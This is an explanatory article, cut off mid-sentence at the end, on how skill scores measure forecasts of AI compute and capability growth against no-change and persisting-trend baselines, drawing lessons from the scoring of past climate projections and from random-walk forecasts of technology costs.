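# Skill scores for AI forecasts: testing predictions of compute and capability growth against a persisting trend

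## What is a skill score, and what does it mean to predict that a trend will persist?

A skill score measures how much more accurate a forecast was than a simple reference forecast that anyone could have made. Meteorologists use it because a forecaster can be accurate just because conditions are easy to predict. Someone who predicts clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, for example, is nearly always right. AI forecasts have the same problem. The computing power that goes into the largest AI models and the capabilities of those models have both grown fast for years, so a forecaster who predicted "a lot more" would have been right without knowing anything. A forecast that extends the recent trend line is harder to beat. No published study appears to run that test on AI forecasts under the name of a skill score, though some come close enough that a reader can calculate the score from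 their numbers.

### The formula

Call the reference forecast the baseline. For a quantity such as a temperature or an amount of computing power, the score is

S = 1 − MSE(forecast) / MSE(baseline)

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes. A perfect forecast has no error, so S is 1. A forecast exactly as accurate as the baseline gets 0, and one that is less accurate gets a negative score, with no lower limit. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) offers a useful reading of the number: it is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the forecast achieved. At S = 0.75, three quarters of the baseline's squared error has gone.

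*Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group of the World Meteorological Organization, lists ten days of temperature forecasts with the temperatures that followed. The guide does not compute a skill score for these forecasts, but we can if we assume the ten days were consecutive. The baseline forecast for each day is then the temperature observed the day before, which is available for all but the first day. Over the remaining nine days, the squared errors add up to 249 for the baseline and 64 for the listed forecasts, so the skill score is S = 1 − 64/249 ≈ 0.74.

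Other versions of the score give different numbers. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) divides root mean squared errors, the square roots of the MSEs, which turns the 0.74 above into 0.49. The sign and the ranking of forecasts on one set of data stay the same, but the score looks much less impressive. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Skill* allows either root mean squared or mean absolute errors. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict how the training of other language models will go, averages ratios of errors across training runs. In its worked example, a forecast has a quarter of the baseline's error on one run and one and a half times the baseline's error on another, for a score of 0.39. Adding up the errors before dividing would have given 0.125. A skill score therefore means little without its formula.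 All the scores below use the MSE version.

EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for weather forecasters, describes the baseline as usually a forecast that takes no effort or knowledge to prepare. The page adds that both forecasts must be evaluated on the same data. This leaves many possible baselines, and for AI forecasts the choice among them matters more than anything else in the formula.

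### What there is to forecast in AI

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. It estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

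A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test problems that a model gets right. It cannot pass 100%, and models now reach the top of new benchmarks sooner and sooner, so any single benchmark gives a short series. One way to get a longer series is to use a capability index, which gives each model a single number estimated from many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to combine overlapping benchmarks into such an index, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known example.

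The other is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model relating its chance of success to task length. The horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50%. It was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. The horizon is a measure of task difficulty, based almost entirely on software tasks, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work unsupervised.

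Capabilities are also getting harder to measure, which limits how precisely forecasts of them can be scored. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure in general.

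### Growth rates and log scales

Compute and time horizons grow exponentially, and their growth rates can be stated in several ways. A quantity that multiplies by g every year doubles every ln 2 / ln g years, so fourfold growth a year means doubling every six months. Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year means doubling every 5.2 months, or growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every 207 days, or roughly 3.4-fold growth a year.

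Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a log scale, because multiplying a quantity by the same factor always adds the same amount to its logarithm. The drift is the slope of that line, which is the average change in the logarithm per period.

Errors are also better measured on the log scale. If the outcome is 25, forecasts of 50 and 12.5 are both wrong by a factor of two, and their log errors are the same size. But their plain squared errors are 625 and 156, so the high forecast looks four times as bad. The problem gets worse when errors are pooled over many years. In a series that grows fivefold a year, a miss by the same factor one year later adds 25 times as much plain squared error, so the last year would almost entirely determine the score.

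Logs also help when measurements are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while no variation of the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down on a log scale without changing its slope. If the starting level and the outcome are both off by that factor, the log error of a trend forecast does not change.

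Progress on a capability index is already roughly linear, so there is no need to take logarithms. The ECI of the leading models has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) came out in September 2024. Benchmark scores can't follow a linear or an exponential trend for long, because they can't exceed 100%. If a score rose from 40% to 70% in a year, a straight line would put it at 130% two years later.

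### Fitted curves, hindcasts and archived forecasts

A line fitted to past data can look like a successful prediction even though it predicted nothing. Kwa and colleagues got their doubling time by fitting a straight line to the log horizons of all their models, including o3. This is an in-sample fit, meaning that the line is judged against the same data used to draw it. Even so, o3 sits noticeably above the line. We can't tell from the published chart how far above it o3 would have been if the line had been fitted only to models up to 2022, because including o3 pulled the line upwards.

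A good fit to past data also doesn't show which curve the trend will follow, because curves that match all the data so far can give very different forecasts for next year. METR reports that an exponential curve fits the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. But METR also points out that the early part of a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, looks just like an exponential, and that small differences in the data can put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

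To test prediction, a forecast has to be made without using the outcome. A hindcast meets this requirement by forecasting a past date using only data available before that date. For example, one could fit data through the end of 2022 and predict the time horizon in 2025. Kwa and colleagues ran a similar check and found that the 2023–2025 trend, measured without the shortest tasks, agrees with the trend since 2019. That is decent evidence of steady growth, but the check works from later data to earlier, while a forecaster has to predict later data from earlier data.

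Knowledge of the outcome can leak into a hindcast, though. Whoever designs one knows roughly what happened and can drift, without intending to cheat, towards methods that would have worked. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026) tests whether AI agents can build models of the El Niño cycle in the Pacific. It scores the models on data from 2015 to 2024, which it withheld from the agents, but if an agent runs on a language model, the training text presumably included accounts of the 2015/16 El Niño.

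An archived forecast can't be adjusted to fit the outcome. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. In March, Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the doubling rate of 2019–2025 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and that the extra hours allowed for a possible speed-up. Measurements may be too imprecise to distinguish a forecast of 24 hours from one of 20. The March estimate for the leading model was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

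A drawback of archived forecasts is that there are few of them, whereas researchers can easily compute as many hindcasts as the data allow.

### Persistence of level and persistence of trend

In weather forecasting, "persistence" usually means predicting no change, for example that tomorrow's temperature will be the same as today's. A more exact name for this is persistence of level. It is hard to beat when the quantity being forecast fluctuates around a fairly stable average. *SciExam for ENSO* uses it as the baseline for every El Niño model, and a model that doesn't beat it has no skill.

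Plain persistence assumes that a solar plant's output will stay the same, but output changes as the sun moves. Solar forecasters therefore use a version called smart persistence. It holds constant the clear-sky index, which is the plant's output relative to what it would produce under a cloudless sky, and accounts for the sun's known path separately. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* notes that this improves on plain persistence. The general approach is to find the part of a system that stays steady for a while and assume that it will remain so.

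With AI, the obvious thing to assume will persist is the growth rate. Persistence of trend is the forecast that a quantity will keep growing at its recent rate. If it has been multiplying by g each year, the forecast for h years ahead is today's level times g to the power h. For a capability index, the forecast is today's level plus h times the yearly gain. The lead time, h, is the time between making the forecast and the date it is about. The recent rate depends on how much of the past the forecaster chooses to use.

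The two baselines can give very different predictions. Suppose training compute has been growing fourfold a year, and two years later it is 25 times its starting level. The no-change baseline predicts 1, and the trend predicts 4 × 4 = 16. Forecaster A predicted 20 and forecaster B predicted 10. Using natural logarithms, the trend's error is ln(25/16) = 0.446 and A's is ln(25/20) = 0.223, half as large. A's squared error is therefore a quarter of the trend's, which gives A a score of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 against the trend.

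| Forecast | Predicted multiple | Log error | Squared log error | Skill against no change | Skill against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 3.219 | 10.361 | 0 | −51 |
| Trend | 16 | 0.446 | 0.199 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Forecaster A | 20 | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| Forecaster B | 10 | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.92 | −3.2 |

Measured against no change, A and B score 0.995 and 0.92, and a reader who saw only those scores would conclude that both understood AI very well. Measured against the trend, A did better than the baseline and B did much worse. Compute grew 25-fold over two years, or fivefold a year. A's forecast of 20 amounts to about 4.5-fold growth a year, so A predicted about half of the speed-up. B's forecast of 10 amounts to about 3.2-fold growth a year, a slowdown that didn't happen, and B would have been much more accurate if it had copied the old rate.

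For a growing series, the no-change baseline is almost worthless. Extending the trend with a ruler is enough to score 0.98 against it. A forecast of 5, which is wrong by a factor of five, still scores 0.75 against no change, the same score that A could get against the trend only by anticipating a departure from it. So when someone reports high skill at forecasting AI, the baseline is the first thing to check. Meteorologists have also been careless about baselines. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* reports that they kept using persistence or the long-term average alone, though they had known for over 30 years that a blend of the two beats either one.

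Low skill against the trend is harder to interpret. It may mean that the forecast was poor, as B's was, or that the series stayed so close to its trend that there was little room for improvement. If the outcome in the example had been 16.5 instead of 25, the trend's 16 would have been off by 3%. A forecast of 18 would have been off by 9%, which is excellent two years out in a field that grows fourfold a year. Yet it would have scored −7, worse than the −3.2 B got for missing by a factor of 2.5.

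The skill score is undefined when the baseline's error is zero, because the calculation divides by that error. This happened in 17 of the 150 reinforcement-learning runs (runs in which a model learns from rewards) in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, where the measured series never moved from its last observed value. Those runs had to be left out of the scoring for every method. A baseline that lands close to the outcome can also change the score enormously, and *Forecast verification* warns that skill scores can be unstable when the sample is small. A's 0.75 rests on one outcome, so luck could easily account for it. It is sensible to pool many forecasts and print the plain errors next to the score, so that readers can tell whether a low score comes from poor forecasts or from a trend that held.

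## What did climate science learn from scoring its old forecasts?

Climate scientists have published numerical forecasts of global temperature since 1970, so the oldest can now be checked against decades of observations. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) scored 17 of these forecasts in its main analysis. Fourteen came from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three came from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The paper scored each forecast against a baseline of no change in temperature, from the forecast's publication to 2017 or to the year the forecast ended, if that was earlier.

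All 17 projections beat the baseline, with scores from 0.19 to 0.93 and an average of 0.69. That average seems to include an eighteenth projection, from the IPCC's 2007 report, which the main analysis left out because ten years was too short a test. Without it, the average is 0.70. Ten of the 17 were statistically consistent with the warming that followed, four projected too much, and three projected too little.

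These published scores use root mean squared errors. A published score S becomes 1 − (1 − S)² in the version that uses mean squared error (MSE), so 0.69 becomes 0.90. The published version is easy to interpret because the study compared trends. A no-change forecast misses the entire observed trend, so the score is roughly one minus the error as a share of the observed warming. A projection of 50% more warming than occurred scores about 0.5.

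### Errors in the model and errors in its inputs

A climate projection has two steps. The modeller first assumes how greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate will change. Their combined effect on the difference between the energy the Earth receives and loses is called the forcing, measured in watts per square metre. The model then calculates how much warming that forcing causes. Either step can go wrong, and the first depends on economic growth, technology and policy, which climate modellers aren't expected to predict.

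Hausfather and colleagues therefore scored a second quantity, the warming per unit of forcing, which they expressed as the warming that would go with a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied transient climate response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Here 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They calculated the ratio once from each model's own temperatures and assumed forcing, and once from observed temperatures and estimates of the real forcing. If a modeller assumed too much forcing, the model's temperature also rises too far, so its ratio stays about the same. The difference between the two ratios is therefore mostly the model's own error.

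The best-known case is the forecast that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Senate in 1988. Of its three scenarios, Hansen and colleagues described Scenario B as perhaps the most plausible. Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than occurred and scored only 0.48. But its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing. According to a 2018 post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, the scenarios dated from 1983, before governments had signed the Montreal Protocol on CFCs, and assumed too much growth in those gases.

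Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing. That matches its published score of 0.79 on the second measure. On a log scale, the inputs account for ln 1.27 / ln 1.54, or about 55% of the error, and the model for the rest. (In the MSE version, the two scores are 0.73 and 0.96.)

The table gives the published scores for eight of the projections, with their uncertainty ranges.

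| Projection | Test ends | Score, temperature over time | Score, temperature relative to forcing | Range, temperature over time | Range, temperature relative to forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.69 to 0.99 | −0.26 to 0.90 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.28 to 0.59 |
| Hansen, 1981, Scenario 1 | 2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0.59 to 0.93 |
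| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.01 to 0.68 | 0.63 to 0.98 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.08 to 0.77 | 0.41 to 0.98 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.48 to 0.89 | −0.46 to 0.84 |
| IPCC first report, 1990 | 2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.29 to 0.87 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| IPCC third report, 2001 | 2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.15 to 0.98 | −0.13 to 0.98 |

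The second measure also lowers some forecasts' scores. Mitchell's projection has one of the best scores for temperature but one of the worst for temperature relative to forcing. In several models of the early 1970s, the atmosphere adjusted to new forcing at once. This ignored the heat that the oceans take up, so the models warmed too much per unit of forcing. They also included only carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. The two errors largely cancelled, so the temperature forecast scored well.

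Lewis (2023), a critic of the models, makes the same complaint about the much later CMIP5 models. These matched the warming from 1970 to 2020, but Lewis estimates that the real forcing grew 1.4 to 1.5 times as much as in the models. If both forcing estimates are right, the models were 40–50% too sensitive. By contrast, RealClimate (2019) had concluded from the study of the older projections that models get the warming right "for mostly the right reasons". Temperature scores alone can't settle this disagreement, and the answer depends heavily on how well the real forcing is known.

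The main weakness of the second measure is that it depends on an estimate of the actual inputs and on the assumption that warming is proportional to forcing. Hansen's three scenarios came from one model and should in principle get similar scores, but Scenario C gets 0.28 and the others get about 0.8. Scenario C's forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000, and Hausfather and colleagues treat its low score as a limitation of the method. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were still consistent with observations, compared with ten on the first.

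### Which baseline was fair in the 1980s?

Hargreaves (2010), in *Skill and uncertainty in climate models*, had already tested Hansen's 1988 forecast and found that it had skill. The test used a no-change baseline, which looks easy for a forecast of warming to beat. Hargreaves's colleague James Annan defended the choice in the post *wiley interdisciplinary reviews climate* on their shared blog (julesandjames, 2010). They had compared 20-year forecasts over the historical record, and assuming no change did better than extending a trend. They tried fitting the trend to periods of up to about 30 years. Apparent trends in 1880–1910 and 1910–1940 had both ended abruptly, so in 1988 there was little reason, apart from the model itself, to expect the latest trend to continue.

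RealClimate repeated the argument in 2018 with a slightly different no-change forecast, which held temperature at its 1964–1983 average. All three of Hansen's scenarios beat that forecast, whichever temperature record RealClimate used.

This is a good way to choose a baseline, because it uses only what a forecaster could have known. But Annan acknowledged that a century of data contains few separate 20-year periods, so the baselines are tested on a small sample. The choice of baseline also changes with time. By 2010 Annan thought most people would consider a continuing trend a good bet, though it was still unclear how many years to fit it over.

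In a 2006 post on julesandjames, Annan suggested that the previous 30 years would be a sensible reference for climate forecasts. One commenter called that a very low bar and proposed extrapolating the trends and cycles of the past century instead. The commenter argued that modellers have an incentive to choose a weak reference and then take credit for skill that simple extrapolation provides. Annan replied that the point of a skill test is to have a common reference for comparisons. Annan agreed that extending the current trend gave a good forecast, but said people knew this only because the models and simple analyses had shown it.

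Both have a point. A trend baseline chosen after the warming relies partly on hindsight, but beating a no-change baseline is still not a demanding test.

### Scenario B against a continuing trend

The size of a persisting trend depends on the period used to measure it. *Climate impact of increasing atmospheric carbon dioxide* (Hansen et al., 1981) reported that the world had warmed by 0.2°C between the mid-1960s and 1980, or about 0.13°C a decade, and by 0.4°C over the past century, or about 0.04°C a decade. RealClimate gives Scenario B's trend for 1984–2017 as 0.28°C a decade, and the observed trend as 0.19°C or 0.21°C, depending on the temperature record.

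If every forecast is a straight line from the same starting point in 1984, the ratio of two forecasts' squared errors equals the ratio of their squared slope errors. With an observed trend of 0.19, Scenario B is off by 0.09 and the shorter-window trend by 0.057, so Scenario B's skill score is 1 − (0.09/0.057)² ≈ −1.5. The other scores also use mean squared error (MSE) and are calculated the same way.

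| Baseline | Baseline's trend (°C per decade) | Scenario B's skill if the world warmed by 0.19 | Scenario B's skill if the world warmed by 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Trend of the past century | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Trend since the mid-1960s | 0.13 | −1.5 | 0.17 |

Against the more recent trend, Scenario B either lost clearly or won narrowly, depending on which of two temperature records is used. The records differ by only 0.02°C a decade. These figures are rough because the baseline trends come from rounded numbers for the start and end of each window. They still count against Annan's statement that Hansen's prediction was skilful "under any reasonable definition of skill", unless a 15-year trend was an unreasonable baseline in 1984. On the historical evidence it probably was, but Annan's statement depends on making that argument.

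RealClimate estimates that with realistic forcing, Scenario B would have predicted warming of 0.20–0.22°C a decade, which would have scored at least 0.72 against the recent trend with either record. The model seems to have contained real information about the climate that the emissions scenario obscured. But nobody had the corrected forcing in 1984, so this score doesn't apply to the forecast as issued.

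Hansen's projection from 1981 did better. *Evaluating a 1981 temperature projection* (van Oldenborgh and Haarsma, 2012) found that the projection underestimated the trend by about 30% but still "easily" beat both no change and a continuation of past trends. That is surely right if the past trend is the century-long one. The comparison with a trend of 0.13°C a decade would have been close, because a projection that is 30% too low is more accurate only if the world warmed by more than 0.19°C a decade.

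### The case for no change

The sharpest dispute about baselines came from Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), who thought that the IPCC's forecasts failed even the easy test of beating a forecast of no change. In *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*, they argued that no change is the right benchmark because temperature varies irregularly on every time scale, as an 800,000-year record from Antarctic ice suggests. Over the record since 1850, the average error of a no-change forecast was 0.18°C at 20 years ahead and 0.24°C at 50 years, which they thought left little room for a better forecast to be useful.

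They then tested the IPCC's 1992 projection of 0.03°C of warming a year against a forecast of no change. For 1992–2008, the projection's total absolute error was 0.98 times that of the no-change forecast when both started from the 1991 temperature, and 0.84 times when both were restarted every year. Against satellite data, the two ratios were 1.82 and 0.95. Depending on the data and method, the IPCC projection's error ranged from 16% lower than that of the no-change forecast to 82% higher.

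Because 17 years is a short test of a long-term forecast, Green and colleagues also applied the same rate to 1851–1975, where its errors were more than seven times those of a no-change forecast. This second test is weak because the IPCC had derived that rate, 0.03°C a year, from a scenario of future emissions. Applied to those 125 years, it gives 3.75°C of warming. A fair test would have run the IPCC's models with the forcing of 1851–1975 and checked the warming they produced.

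RealClimate had answered an earlier paper by Green and Armstrong in 2007. It said that IPCC projections had already beaten the no-change forecast. It also said that climate models don't extrapolate past temperatures, so withholding part of the temperature record isn't the right way to test them. The models had passed other tests on new data, such as predicting the effects of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. RealClimate also dismissed a bet that Green and Armstrong had proposed, saying it was a bet on year-to-year noise.

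Armstrong had challenged the former US vice-president Al Gore to bet that the IPCC's warming rate would predict temperatures from 2008 to 2017 better than a forecast of no change. Green, Soon and Armstrong (2013), in *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change*, reported that the no-change forecast was ahead after five years, with a total error 14% smaller. Five years of data are very weak evidence about a warming trend, as RealClimate had warned. Over the longer record, the IPCC's rate was too high but still more accurate than no change. The IPCC's closely related 1990 projection has a skill score of 0.63 through 2017. The score is higher relative to forcing, at 0.86, because the projection assumed forcing that grew 55% faster than it actually did.

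The two sides agreed, more than they seemed to notice, that a forecast of no change is hard to beat. Green and colleagues compared it with six statistical extrapolation methods over lead times of up to 20 years and found that its errors were 2% smaller than the average of the six. Hargreaves and Annan also found it hard to beat on the historical record. Although both sides used this baseline, they reached opposite conclusions about the forecasts, mainly because they chose different test periods and treated the inputs differently.

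### A harder baseline over ten years

Suckling and Smith (2013), in *An Evaluation of Decadal Probability Forecasts from State-of-the-Art Climate Models*, set a more demanding test. They compared four climate simulation models with a statistical model that contains no physics. The four models came from a European project that had produced ten-year hindcasts, launched every five years from 1960.

The statistical model, called dynamic climatology, starts from the latest observed temperature. To forecast five years ahead, it adds each five-year change in the record to that temperature separately, which gives a distribution of possible outcomes. The distribution is centred roughly on the latest temperature plus the average past change, so the method closely resembles persistence of trend with a long estimation window. Its spread reflects how much past five-year changes varied around their average.

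Suckling and Smith scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the temperature that occurred. All four simulation models did systematically worse than the statistical model at forecasting global temperature, and none significantly beat it at any lead time from one to ten years. In some cases the statistical model assigned up to 16 times as much probability to the outcome. It did about as well when it used only data from before each forecast's launch.

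The statistical model also beat a straight line fitted to the temperatures from 1950, or from earlier start dates, up to the launch. This matters when building a trend baseline, because a fitted line can miss the latest observation, while dynamic climatology always starts from it. Suckling and Smith stress that they didn't intend the straight line as a serious competitor.

The uncertainty is large because there were at most nine launch dates. The comparison was also a hindcast, so the builders of the simulation models already knew the history they were trying to reproduce. That knowledge should have helped them, which makes the poor result more telling. The result is still consistent with the good scores for the old projections. Natural variability can hide the effect of greenhouse gases over a few years, but that effect dominates over several decades. Dynamic climatology is also a much harder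 baseline to beat than no change.

### Lessons for scoring other forecasts

The choice of baseline can decide whether a forecast appears skillful, and researchers can keep using an easy baseline out of habit. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) scored projections that the company's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003. Their average skill score was 67%, close to the 69% for academic and government models, and one projection from 1985 reached 99%. The baseline was again no change, even for projections made in 2003, when warming was well established. The scores support the study's claim that the company's scientists understood global warming about as well as other scientists did, but they don't show how many of the later projections would have beaten a continuing trend. Forecasters can avoid this problem by repeating Hargreaves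 and Annan's approach for each new period, testing the candidate baselines on data from before the forecast and using the one that did best.

Inputs and model can be scored separately only if forecasters publish their assumed inputs along with their predictions. Hausfather and colleagues could include only papers that gave future carbon dioxide levels as well as temperatures. A forecast of AI capability that assumes a certain growth in training compute also has to state that growth, or nobody can later tell whether the compute assumption or the model was wrong.

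Skill scores from short test periods have wide uncertainty ranges. The IPCC's 2001 projection has a median score of 0.81 after 17 years, but its range runs from 0.15 to 0.98, or from barely better than a no-change forecast to nearly perfect. Hansen's Scenario 1 from 1981, tested over 37 years, has a narrower range of 0.81 to 0.99. The length of the test isn't the only factor, because a 1993 projection still has a range of 0.20 to 0.97 after 25 years. Publishing a score without its range can therefore make a forecast look far better tested than it is.

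## How should a persistence-of-trend baseline be calculated?

A persistence-of-trend baseline needs a starting level and a growth rate. One common method fits a straight line through past data and extends it. Another starts from the latest observation and adds the average past growth. Given the same data, the two methods can produce forecasts that differ by a factor of nearly two. Anyone who calculates a skill score therefore has to choose between them and decide how much of the past to use.

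### A fitted line or a random walk

Both methods work on the logarithm of the quantity, y. The fitted line assumes

y_t = y_0 + μt + e_t

where y_0 is the height of the line at the start, μ is its slope, and e_t is the deviation in year t. The method of least squares finds the line with the smallest total squared deviation, and the forecast is the height of that line at the future date. Deviations are temporary under this assumption. A value far above the line this year is no reason to expect another one next year.

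The random walk with drift assumes

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Each year the series moves by the drift μ plus a random shock n_t, and the following year starts from wherever the shock left it. Shocks are therefore permanent. For a lead time of τ years, the forecast is

ŷ_{t+τ} = y_t + μ̂τ

where the hats mark a forecast or an estimate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used this method to forecast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They estimated the drift as the average of the latest m yearly changes, where m is the length of the estimation window:

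μ̂ = [(y_{t−m+1} − y_{t−m}) + … + (y_t − y_{t−1})] / m = (y_t − y_{t−m}) / m

Only the first and last observations in the window affect the drift, because every observation between them is added once and subtracted once.

This makes the forecast sensitive to those two points. Suppose training compute grew fourfold a year across six yearly observations, except that the last is twice as high as the trend implies. The extra factor of two might be temporary, such as a measurement error, or permanent, with fourfold growth continuing from the higher level. The table shows each forecast divided by the outcome, so 1 is a perfect forecast.

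| Lead time | Method | If the doubling was temporary | If it was permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Random walk | 2.30 | 1.15 |
| 1 year | Fitted line | 1.59 | 0.79 |
| 5 years | Random walk | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 years | Fitted line | 2.36 | 1.18 |

If the latest value is temporarily double the trend, the random walk includes that surplus twice, once in the starting level and again in the drift. After five years the inflated drift has added another factor of two, so the forecast is 4 times too high. A longer window reduces the error from the drift but not the error from the starting level. With twenty years of growth in the window, the five-year forecast would be 2.4 times too high.

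An unusual first observation affects only the drift. If the first of the six values were double what it should be, the five-year forecast would be half what it should be. An unusual value in the middle can shift the fitted line but wouldn't change the random walk's forecast.

### The cost of choosing wrongly

It is often hard to tell from a short series whether shocks are permanent. In *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, Clements and Hendry (2000) therefore asked how much accuracy a forecaster loses by using the wrong method. If the data scatter around a fixed line and the forecaster knows its slope, the random walk has twice the squared error of the line. The opposite mistake can increase the error far more. If shocks are permanent and the forecaster has 200 past observations, a fitted line has about 28 times the squared error of the random walk one step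 ahead, because the series may have moved far from the line.

The next table makes the same comparison for shorter windows, using the two equations above with independent shocks. Each number is the wrong method's expected squared error divided by the right method's.

| Mistake | Lead time | Five-year window | Twenty-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted line when shocks are permanent | 1 year | 1.35 | 3.3 |
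| Fitted line when shocks are permanent | 5 years | 1.09 | 1.5 |
| Random walk when deviations are temporary | 1 year | 1.33 | 1.7 |
| Random walk when deviations are temporary | 5 years | 1.37 | 2.0 |

With a five-year window, the two mistakes are about equally serious one year ahead, but the random walk is the riskier choice five years ahead. With a long window and a short lead time, the fitted line is riskier. But the random walk can also do badly with a long window. If deviations from the trend are temporary and the window and lead time are both twenty years, its squared error is 2.7 times the line's.

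Results from real data mostly favour the random walk. Farmer and Lafond report that it was more accurate on average for technology costs, especially at short lead times. When Clements and Hendry compared four models on British national income from 1870 to 1993, the simple fitted line was the least accurate at lead times of up to 50 years. Lines did better at longer lead times, but there were very few forecasts to compare. In demography, *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* describes a 1997 test in which a separate random walk with drift for each age group gave better short-term forecasts than several models that linked the groups.

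Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, considered starting their forecasts from the last observation but chose the fitted line, partly because it gave more stable errors. Their forecast for solar electricity shows how the two methods differ. Costs had recently risen above the long-run trend, so the fitted line implied a sharp drop within a year. Industry experts also expected the rise to be brief. A random walk forecast would have started from the high cost and stayed above the line for years.

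The choice between a trend line and a random walk depends on whether surprises in the series last. Measurement error is temporary, which favours the trend line for noisy capability measures. For training compute, the random walk is favoured because a larger computing cluster stays in use.

### How the error grows

The random walk has another advantage as a baseline, which is that its expected error follows a simple formula. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves two terms:

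error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (n_{t+1} + … + n_{t+τ})

The first term is the error in the estimated drift, repeated every year. The second is the sum of the future shocks. Call the standard deviation of a yearly shock K. An average of m independent changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ², so the drift contributes K²τ²/m. The τ future shocks contribute K²τ. The expected squared error is therefore

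K²(τ + τ²/m)

With a five-year window, the expected squared error is 1.2K² one year ahead, 10K² five years ahead and 30K² ten years ahead. The shocks and the error in the estimated drift contribute equally at five years, and the drift error contributes more beyond that.

Now consider a forecaster who knows the true drift but has no idea what shocks are coming. The drift term disappears and the expected squared error is K²τ. Against the baseline, the forecaster's skill is

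S = 1 − τ / (τ + τ²/m) = τ / (m + τ)

This is the score to expect after pooling many forecasts. A single forecast can land far from it.

| Lead time | Five-year window | Ten-year window | Sixteen-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 5 years | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 10 years | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

This forecaster scores 0.50 without foreseeing any surprises, because the baseline had a poor estimate of the growth rate. Even a forecaster who doesn't know the true drift can beat a short-window baseline by using a longer window. For example, the same random walk fitted to sixteen years of data would score 1 − (1 + 5/16)/(1 + 5/5) ≈ 0.34 against the five-year baseline at a lead time of five years.

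The table also shows how little a forecaster can expect to improve on a good baseline if the drift is constant and the shocks are unpredictable. One year ahead, the highest expected skill score against a baseline with a sixteen-year window is 0.06. A forecaster can do better only by anticipating shocks or a change in the drift, which is the kind of knowledge a skill score should reward.

### What 53 technologies showed

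The formula depends on assumptions that may not hold, so Farmer and Lafond tested it with hindcasts. From yearly cost data for 66 technologies, they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For every possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year in the record. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 had lead times of up to 20 years.

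Most of these forecasts overlap, so they contain much less information than the same number of independent forecasts would. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of data sets with the same structure and ran the same forecasts on them to see how much the average error varies by chance.

The error grew with lead time in the way the formula predicts, but it was about twice as large as the formula implies for independent shocks. The likely reason is that a good year tends to follow a good year. Farmer and Lafond added this to the model by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year:

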